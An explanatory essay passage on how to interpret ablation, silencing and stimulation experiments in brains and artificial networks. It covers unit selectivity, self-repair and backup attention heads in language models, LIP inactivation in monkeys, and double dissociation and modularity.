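Increasing selectivity had the opposite effect. In ResNet18, accuracy fell even at the smallest positive α tested and dropped to about 25% at α = 5. Sparse activity did not cause the decline, because accuracy had already fallen at a setting where most units were still active for at least 80% of images.

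A network could reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the rotated version of network 1. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers may have kept much of their selectivity in combinations of units, which the single-unit index does not measure.

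This experiment tests whether a network needs selective units in the first place, whereas ablation tests whether a trained network can manage without the ones it has. Ablation is like sending the town hall's marriage clerks home when the other clerks have never issued a marriage licence. This experiment is like opening a new town hall where every clerk learns every job, which could run well even if the old one could not cope without its specialists. So although image classifiers can learn to work with little selectivity, the selective units in an ordinary classifier may still be important. Blocking the APL neuron in flies also changed a property of the code without removing the cells that carried it, but those flies had already developed with a normal code.

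*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) presents single units as one of two case studies of misleading intuitions. Researchers often illustrate a unit with the picture that activates it most. This encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit does a distinct part of the network's work, and that other units behave similarly. Even the first assumption can be wrong. If a unit responds to random visual noise, a program searching for the picture that activates it most might produce a plain grey square.

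### Why ablation studies disagreed

Ablation studies before 2020 gave conflicting results, which Leavitt and Morcos review in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Morcos and colleagues (2018) used ablation and other methods and found that networks with more selective units generalized to new images no better than other networks, and sometimes worse. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that ablating selective units lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the class a unit preferred. Accuracy for other classes often rose, so overall accuracy could stay the same.

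Results from language networks were also mixed. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. The most famous selective unit of the time was the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues (2017) found in a recurrent network trained to predict text. Its activity tracked whether a text's tone was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated it, the effects on performance were ambiguous.

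Redundancy could explain some of the weak effects of removing single units. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both abolishes the function. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed Morcos and colleagues' results for single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared beneficial. A weak effect from removing one unit is therefore poor evidence that its selectivity is irrelevant. But redundancy shouldn't be assumed whenever an ablation has little effect, since researchers can test for it by removing larger groups of units and comparing the effects with those of removing random groups of the same size.

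### Selective units in language models

Tests from 2026 show that selectivity alone is a poor predictor of which units a language model depends on. Silencing selective units often does little harm to performance and can even improve it, although in some cases interfering with a single unit disrupts recall of one person or place.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) set units associated with syntax to zero and, for comparison, did the same to random units. In models without special preparation, accuracy fell by at most about 3%. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) silenced units selective for semantic roles, such as the agent that performs an action, before training the models further on a labelling task. Silencing the agent units lowered the overall score from 2.2% to 1.2% in the smallest model but raised it from 5.4% to 11.2% in the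 largest. The paper attributes the improvement to interference between roles. The scores are low and come from single runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

A unit can also have a specific effect on a behavior without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the language model GPT-2 had to predict which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The researchers ablated directions from a sparse autoencoder, each most active when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one direction reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by an average of 0.67, from an initial 3.71, and had essentially no effect for other names. But after they removed fifteen directions together, the model still gave the right name 98% of the time.

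The strongest evidence for single units comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues' *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which looked for "entity cells" in seven language models. They gave each model phrases about 200 well-known people, places and other things, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For each one, they chose the feed-forward unit with the strongest and most consistent activity across phrases, then multiplied its activity by a negative number. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the Barack Obama unit's activity by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In this model, 131 of the 200 units passed the test for a specific effect. The evidence was weaker in the other models.

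Multiplying a unit's output by −3 reverses and triples it, which is a stronger intervention than silencing the unit. This reversed signal may stop the model from recalling Obama even if it could still do so with the unit silenced. Yona and colleagues also tried activating the units. They replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the chosen unit's activity at that position. For 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a unit for something else. They chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, which may have made the success rate higher than a fixed strength would.

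These units do not always stand for one thing. One unit ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy, and another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, much as the Aniston cell also responded to her co-star. A model also stores information about far more than 200 people and places, so the units may respond to many others that the researchers did not test.

How selective a unit looks can depend heavily on the inputs being compared. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines units whose activity closely matches that of units in independently trained models. One of these responded to the programming language JavaScript. When the researchers used its activity to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several languages, it scored 0.98 out of 1. A unit without such a match was also active on JavaScript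 in general text, but it scored only 0.09 on the same test, apparently because it responded to web programming more broadly.

The matched units, which recur across models, became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed much less selective. Ablating the matched units as a group sharply reduced model performance. But the researchers had chosen these units because they recur, so the damage doesn't show that selectivity made them important.

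It may be better to choose units by their estimated effect on a task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ablated the 0.1% of units with the highest estimated effect on one task while the model performed a different task. If the model is modular, this should harm tasks in the same domain much more than tasks in other domains. Because the tested tasks played no part in choosing the units, such a difference would be evidence for a module, whether or not the units' activity looks selective.

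Estimates of the effects of sets of units become unreliable when the sets are too small. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated how much feed-forward units mattered for reasoning in two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings. In a model with 8,960 such units per layer, the correlation was 0.06 for single units, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The paper attributes this to effects that cancel out, as well as redundancy. This doesn't contradict the results for entity cells, because a unit could be important for recalling facts about Obama and still have too small an effect on reasoning to measure.

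## Localization: where activity appears and where a function depends

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether functions have fixed places in the brain long before anyone could record from single cells. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who seemed to understand speech but could say little except the syllable "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe, and later found damage in the same region in other patients who had lost their speech. He concluded that speaking depends on that region. The American psychologist Karl Lashley came close to the opposite view in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). He removed parts of the cortex from rats and found that their ability to learn mazes depended much more on how much tissue he removed than on where.

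The two findings are compatible. A rat can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, so many parts of the cortex may contribute, while speaking may depend more heavily on one part. Both men relied on evidence from brain damage. Recordings and brain scans later made it much easier to collect a different kind of evidence by mapping where activity appears during a task. People can misread these maps by assuming that an active area is the place that carries out the function, or that a quiet area is uninvolved.

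### Active areas and quiet areas

Some neurons in two neighbouring areas of the monkey's parietal cortex, called VIP and LIP, change their firing with the number of items in a picture. DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, tested whether these areas have a specific role in judging number. They silenced each area in two monkeys with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons' firing. The monkeys looked at two groups of dots and chose one with an eye movement. In one task the correct group had more red dots, and in the other, which was about as difficult, its dots were redder. Silencing either area impaired both judgements to a similar degree, so the areas seem to contribute to something the tasks share, such as attention or comparing two quantities.

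A related mistake is to work backwards from activity to a mental process. Suppose people solve a puzzle in a scanner, an area known from language studies becomes active, and the researcher concludes that they were talking to themselves. The psychologist Russell Poldrack drew attention to this kind of reasoning, called reverse inference, in 2006. Its strength follows from Bayes' rule. If L means that the task involves language and A that the area is active, then

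P(L | A) = P(A | L)P(L) / [P(A | L)P(L) + P(A | not L)P(not L)]

Suppose the area is active in 80% of tasks that involve language and 40% of those that don't, and that before the scan the researcher thought the puzzle was equally likely to involve language or not. The probability that it involves language is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If the area were active in only 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 94%. The conclusion therefore depends on how often the area is active in tasks the researcher did not run. Even at 94%, the activity only indicates which process occurred, and another area may have carried it out.

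With the original figures, there is still a 25% probability that the task involves language when the area is quiet (0.1/(0.1 + 0.3)). An area can also look quiet because the method missed its activity, for example because metal electrodes miss cells that seldom fire.

Inactivity is easy to misread in artificial networks too. If a ReLU unit's activity is zero on some input, ablating it by setting it to zero changes nothing on that input, whatever the unit does on others. But inactivity can still carry information: if a unit is active whenever a sentence contains "not", its inactivity helps the model distinguish sentences without that word. An inactive unit may also become active if another unit is removed.

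### A map of the mouse brain during one task

The most complete activity map of this kind comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 12 laboratories in Europe and the United States. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice with 699 probes that passed through 279 brain areas. Software sorted the spikes into 621,733 units, many of which mix the spikes of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

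All the mice did the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. It received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The researchers then asked in which of 201 well-sampled regions the activity reflected each part of the task. They used several methods, three of which give a count of regions:

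| What the activity reflected | Predicting it from a group of neurons | Testing single neurons | Comparing average population activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Choice, just before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | not tested | not tested |

Activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere, while activity related to the pattern appeared in fewer regions. But the number of regions for the pattern ranges from 19 to 104 depending on the method, so vision can look localized or widespread in the same recordings. The prediction method can detect weak signals spread over many neurons, but it doesn't separate the pattern's side from the mouse's choice, which usually match. The single-neuron test holds the other variables constant but misses weak signals. Comparing average activity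 also controls for the other variables, and it gains sensitivity by pooling neurons from different mice.

In the single-neuron test, only 0.5% of all neurons responded to which side the pattern appeared on, and 4% to the choice. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% responded to the pattern. Angelaki and colleagues suggest that many of the others respond to parts of the screen where no pattern appeared. Those neurons may be as involved in vision as the neurons that did respond.

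The label given to activity on a map can also be wrong. The mouse licks up its water reward, and much of the population activity after rewards rose and fell with the licking, about ten times a second. The researchers therefore think movement accounts for more of this activity than reward does. Signals related to turning the wheel could also come from several sources, including planning the movement, feeling the paws move and general arousal.

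Angelaki and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot determine whether different brain systems make specific contributions to the decision. They also write that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. The second claim seems too strong if "serves" means that the behaviour depends on those systems. Signals about the choice appeared in many systems before the wheel moved, but some of these systems may only have received a copy of a decision made elsewhere. The researchers also cite experiments in which silencing regions with such signals had little effect on behaviour.

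Researchers can separate these possibilities by combining recording with inactivation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments in which monkeys judged motion or shape. The researchers measured how well slow electrical signals in a visual area predicted the monkeys' choices, then silenced the neurons there and measured again to distinguish causal from noncausal parts of the signal.

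### Silencing area LIP

LIP, one of the two areas in the number experiment, is also the best-known example of an area whose activity tracks a decision. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides whether most are going left or right, and looks at a target on that side. Many LIP neurons keep firing while the monkey waits to look at a target in their part of the visual field. During the decision, their firing reflects the evidence accumulated so far. Recordings alone can't localize a function, but if they could, LIP would be a strong candidate for where such decisions are made.

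In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with muscimol during a task of this kind and found no effect on the monkeys' choices. Another team found only small biases in choice. One interpretation is that LIP only reflects a decision that other areas make.

The effect of silencing LIP also depends on the task. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, let two monkeys choose between two equally rewarded targets, one on each side. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 23–36% when the monkeys chose with their eyes, but by only 11–12% when they moved a joystick. The monkeys could still look normally at a target shown alone, so a study that used only single targets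 would have found no effect on eye movements.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier teams had silenced too little of LIP and that other neurons had compensated. They first mapped the neurons that keep firing before an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that earlier teams had. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus had made neurons in the area produce a receptor that let another drug silence them.

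In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60% of trials when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80–100% when it favoured the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. This decline was statistically clear in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth. The initial bias also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

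Recovery of the silenced tissue can't explain this, because recordings showed that the area stayed silent throughout each session. The monkeys' compensation in the practised task also didn't generalize. When the researchers offered two of them treats on both sides at once at the end of the experiment, both still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side.

Averaging over a session can hide an effect like this. Suppose silencing an area lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points at first, and the drop shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials. Over a session of 2,000 trials, the average drop is only 2.5 points. The smaller injections may also have made the effect harder to detect, because they left more LIP neurons available to compensate. But the earlier experiments also differed in difficulty, target positions and the display of moving dots, so the comparison doesn't show which difference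 was responsible.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". LIP seems to contribute to the decision in an intact monkey, since silencing it changes the monkey's choices, but after a few hundred trials the monkey can decide nearly as well without it. In the town hall, this would be like licences falling sharply on the morning the twenty clerks stay home, then returning to normal by the afternoon with the clerks still absent. Someone who counted only the afternoon's licences would think the twenty clerks had played no part in issuing licences.

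The early deficit is important because, without it, the later normal performance would fit equally well with LIP never having mattered. The deficit isn't conclusive evidence that LIP mattered, because suddenly silencing an area can also disturb other areas that receive its signals. The experiment also didn't show where the compensation came from. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest the spared part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere and frontal areas with similar neurons.

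Inactivation can also show the order in which areas act. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements, while recording from LIP. With the colliculus silenced, LIP activity built up for longer before the monkey decided, and reached 26.4 spikes per second instead of 20.6. This suggests that the mechanism that ends the decision process is downstream of LIP, even though LIP activity tracks the process until it ends.

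### Self-repair in language models

Parts of a language model can also compensate for one another. Most of the evidence concerns attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block that each carry their own information between tokens. Researchers measure the effects of removing a part in logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Because every block adds its result to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much one head or layer directly adds to the right token's logit. If no other part of the model changed in response, removing that head or layer would lower the logit by that amount.

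In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that the drop was usually smaller. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while a model with 7 billion parameters completed factual sentences. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model's training never switched parts off at random, so it had not learned this as a defence against missing parts.

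In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

Perhaps 30% of this self-repair comes from rescaling, not from changes in other heads or blocks. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor raises everything else by 2%. Removing the head then changes the logit to 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead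 of 0.5.

Other heads do respond, however. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three main heads while holding the backups at their normal output lowered the preference by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

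Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be impossible to recognize in an intact model. For example, suppose a network's output is a + b − ab, where units a and b both have activity 1, and a third unit, n, also has activity 1 but no connection to the output. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either b or n is removed or slightly changed. But once a is removed, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

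To find backups, they therefore rank heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows after the main heads are removed. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing three other heads that did similar damage did not reveal these backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

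### Backup or released brake?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over in such cases. In their account, some parts of a model always oppose the main signal, and oppose it less when it weakens. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first unit lowers the total to 0, because the second then has nothing to subtract. The loss is 2 instead of 3, which looks as if something had repaired a third of the damage.

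To test this, they had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, and measured what other parts contributed. A part that switches on only when the main signal fails should stay level and then rise. A constant opponent should change in proportion to the signal, along the line

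contribution = c + γλ

where λ is 1 at full strength, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. A negative γ means that the part contributes more to the right verdict as the main signal weakens.

Of 81 directions in later parts of the models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them and positive for the other 16, which passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. This supports a steady change over a sudden switch, though it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts. However, on the task with names in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

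Both accounts may describe the same heads. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' contribution grow gradually as they removed more of the main heads. The two accounts differ on whether a head that contributed a little before the damage and more afterward has taken over a job or continued to follow the same rule. In either case, a small drop in the output doesn't mean the missing part was contributing little.

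The size of the response depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the task with names to compare six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. When they removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model made up for the whole loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the score of the leading name. Before the removal, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest could recover less by reducing this suppression.

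In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed a larger contribution and then stopped selected heads from responding:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Drop when other heads could respond | Drop when selected heads could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

All values are in logits, and the negative drop means the smallest model did slightly better after the damage. Preventing the response made the damage worse at every model size, so the larger models also had protective responses, but these offset less of the loss. These results come from one kind of sentence, and other abilities may not follow the same pattern.

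The monkeys needed hundreds of trials to recover, which suggests some form of learning. In these experiments, the language models recovered while processing a single input, with their weights fixed. Running more inputs would not reveal an early deficit like the monkeys', because every input starts from the same state.

### What a null ablation result licenses

A null result supports only the claim that performance fell by no more than a certain amount when a part was set to a particular value, on the inputs tested and with the rest of the system free to respond. The amount matters because a small experiment may find "no significant effect" even when the true effect is large. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation doesn't need to know whether another head compensates, as long as the model still works. But the same result doesn't show that the head does nothing in the intact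 model.

Even the narrow statement requires that the ablation removed what it was supposed to remove. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a model's activity, then delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still performs the task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the deletion and found that it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, so the information was still present in other directions. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size, most of the model's task performance depended on activity that had looked irrelevant. In the monkeys, the corresponding check was to record from LIP and confirm that it was silent.

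Removing a whole head can also give misleading results. An attention block mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream, so setting numbers to zero after the mixing doesn't remove one head cleanly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this with removing heads before the mixing, using a simple copying task. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. The paper also recommends a continuous measure with room to change, because an ablation can reduce a correct answer's margin from, say, 5 logits to 1 without changing accuracy.

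Comparing a null result with other ablations helps show whether the experiment could have detected an effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests a model trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Removing the attention heads that seemed to reflect how genes regulate one another had no effect on the model's predictions, but removing 20 random heads lowered the score slightly, from about 0.704 to 0.697, so the test could detect a small loss. Neither replacing the top-ranked heads' attention patterns with uniform ones nor silencing some of the feed-forward blocks had an effect. Because the different interventions agreed, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the null result, although the model could still have compensated for each.

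Researchers can test for compensation in an artificial network by ablating a part while holding the likely backups at their normal activity. If performance falls only when the backups are held this way, the part normally contributes to the task, but the backups can compensate for its loss. Researchers cannot do this with all the other neurons in a monkey's brain, so the closest substitute is to look at the first trials after silencing, before the animal has had time to adapt.

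## What lesions and stimulation can establish

When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP, they found that it contributes to a monkey's decisions but isn't necessary for them. Silencing could not show whether activity in LIP is sufficient to produce a decision. Testing for contribution, necessity and sufficiency requires different experiments, but people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

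### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

A part contributes to a behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, even after the rest of the system has had a chance to compensate. Researchers usually call a part sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour with the rest of the system intact. Less often, they mean that the part produces the behaviour with everything else silenced.

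| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The part contributes | Silence it briefly, or change its activity in steps |
| The part is necessary | Silence it for long enough to allow compensation |
| The part is sufficient, given the rest | Stimulate it, or restore its normal activity after disrupting the system |
| At least one of several parts is necessary | Silence them separately and then together |

Silencing and restoring can give opposite results for the same part. Suppose two units, a and b, drive an output. If either unit is enough, silencing a alone leaves the output intact, but restoring a alone after both have been silenced brings the output back. If both units are needed, silencing a alone stops the output, but restoring a alone after both have been silenced does not bring it back.

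| Active units | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the network where either unit is enough, silencing unit a leaves the output at 1, but silencing both units and then restoring a raises it from 0 to 1. In the network that needs both units, silencing a lowers the output from 1 to 0, but silencing both and then restoring a leaves it at 0. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would conclude that a does nothing in one of the two networks.

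Eye movement control in monkeys resembles the network in which either unit is enough. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger an eye movement. According to *Methods matter*, permanently removing one causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. The amount of missing tissue doesn't fully explain such results. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note that damage to both hemispheres can be catastrophic, while equally extensive damage to one may have little effect. They reproduced this difference in a simulated network.

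### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about language models by three levels of causal reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. With h for the activity of some part and y for the output, the levels concern three quantities:

- Association: p(y | h), the probability of an output when the researcher observes activity h.
- Intervention: p(y | do(h = h′)), its probability when the researcher sets the activity to h′.
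- Counterfactual: the output that one particular input would have produced if the activity had been h′.

If overwriting the activity in a layer raises a model's refusal rate from 20% to 70%, intervening there changes refusal on prompts like those tested. This doesn't show that the layer contains the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual question would be whether the model would have refused a particular harmful request that it answered, had its activity been different.

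Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that a given output would have been different without a particular part. An average can hide such differences. If an ablation makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed.

Some researchers argue that ordinary ablations can't establish counterfactuals without a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This is a serious obstacle in a brain, since nobody can rerun the same moment with one neuron silenced. It seems less serious in a language model with known weights and no random sampling, because the researcher can run the same input twice and change only one thing. The researcher still has to choose the reference value and decide whether later parts may respond. The second choice can matter a lot, because backup heads can compensate for an ablated head.

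Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. The comparison relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely by convention, so it doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

### The argument from double dissociation

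Double dissociations were evidence for separate parts of the mind long before anyone ablated a language model. Medler and colleagues (2005) give the classic example. Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could not speak, while patients described by the neurologist Carl Wernicke, with damage further back in the brain, could speak but understood little. The inference from such cases to modules has several premises:

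1. Damage to part P impairs task A more than task B, and damage to part Q impairs B more than A.
2. Differences in the amount of damage do not explain this pattern.
3. The undamaged parts continue to work as before.
4. The tasks differ only in the functions the researcher has in mind.
5. Only a system with separate modules would produce the pattern.

If all five premises are true, P is a module for A and Q is a module for B. Researchers observe only the first directly.

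Different amounts of damage can produce a double dissociation even when both tasks draw on the same resource, if they depend on it in different ways. Suppose a patient with 70% of the resource left scores 70% on task A and 90% on task B, while a patient with 30% left scores 30% on A and 10% on B. The first patient does better on B than on A and the second does better on A than on B, but they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact. Researchers can recognize it here because the first patient outperforms the second on both tasks. A stronger double dissociation requires each patient to outperform the other on one task. In an artificial network, researchers can also increase the damage in steps and see whether the two performance curves cross.

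### A double dissociation in one reading network

Two patients with reading disorders meet this stricter test. Bullinaria reports that one, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a similar double dissociation in a network without such modules. The network, which Plaut had developed with Tim Shallice, mapped 40 written words to their meanings and then to their pronunciations. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden units between these stages. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, which helped the network settle on the right meaning when its initial result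 was only approximate.

Abstract words had fewer active meaning units than concrete words, so their code was sparser. To read abstract words, the network depended less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections from the letters. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units impaired its reading of abstract words more, while removing connections to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more. Both sets of connections helped the network read both kinds of word.

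Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is about the word "module", since the two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word. If damage to a functional module must leave other functions largely intact, the patients are weak evidence for one anyway, because PW failed to read a third of the concrete words and CAV failed to read nearly half of the abstract ones.

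Plaut also found that equally large lesions could have different effects, which is a problem for studies of single patients. If most lesions at one site harm abstract words but a few harm concrete words, two unusual patients could have damage to the same site and show opposite deficits. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports this in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units, where random damage to the connections between the two groups could produce either deficit. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words, which the paper interprets as a sign of partial modularity.

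Small networks can exaggerate this variation. Suppose an output unit is active because its inputs add up to 5. If the inputs are 8 and −3, losing the 8 makes the total negative, whereas if there are 100 inputs of 0.05, losing any one hardly matters. In networks that learned both regular and irregular patterns, Bullinaria and the psychologist Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations disappeared when the networks had many more hidden units, often tens or hundreds of times the minimum needed for the task. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so their small size may partly explain the variation between individual lesions.

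However, size doesn't make double dissociation reliable evidence of modules. Bullinaria reports that damage throughout a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. In the English past tense, "went" would be a common irregular item and "ambled" a rare regular one. Frequency helps the common irregular items withstand damage, and regularity helps the rare regular ones, but how quickly each is lost depends on the type of damage. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a general method for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can be useful if it rules out theories that can't reproduce it.

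### A transistor for *Donkey Kong*

A part can pass the ablation test perfectly and still be mislabelled. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the Atari video game system's chip, which engineers understand completely. They treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

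Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect on any game when removed, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped one or two. A transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* and another whose removal stops only *Space Invaders* form a perfect double dissociation, because each removal stops one game and leaves the other intact. The chip also can't reorganize itself, so compensation doesn't complicate the result.

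Jonas and Kording call the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. One of the three games might need an operation that the other two don't use, but a fourth game could need it too. The mistake is to assume that the games differ only in the function of interest. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, though neuroscientists can rarely find behaviours that isolate one operation in a brain.

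The lesion results are correct, because *Donkey Kong* doesn't start without that transistor. The transistor even meets the definition of a functional module relative to the three games. Like the marriage clerks who also issued birth certificates, it looks specialized for one task because the researchers tested so few.

### Effects at a distance

Researchers who use lesion studies often assume that damage to one part of a system leaves the rest working normally. According to Medler and colleagues, the psychologist Martha Farah named an assumption of this kind the "locality assumption" in 1994.

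In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that briefly disrupting a brain area in rats and songbirds could affect behaviour very differently from permanently removing it. Silencing a forebrain region in the songbirds disrupted song, but an indirect effect on activity in a second, downstream area could account for the disruption. The birds recovered once the second area had adjusted. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*) that nobody had shown such effects at a distance so explicitly before.

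*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes instructive areas, which provide information that the task requires, from permissive areas, which only keep other areas in working order. In the town hall, the clerks who run the boiler might be permissive. If they stay home on a cold day, the marriage office stops issuing licences until somebody brings heaters, even though the boiler clerks never see an application.

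Recovery alone can't distinguish the two roles, because an animal may have learned to use another source of information, or a downstream area may have adjusted to the missing input. To separate these possibilities, Quintana and colleagues used blue light to silence V1 in 13 mice that had learned to detect faint visual patterns. The mice's V1 neurons produced a protein that allowed the light to silence them.

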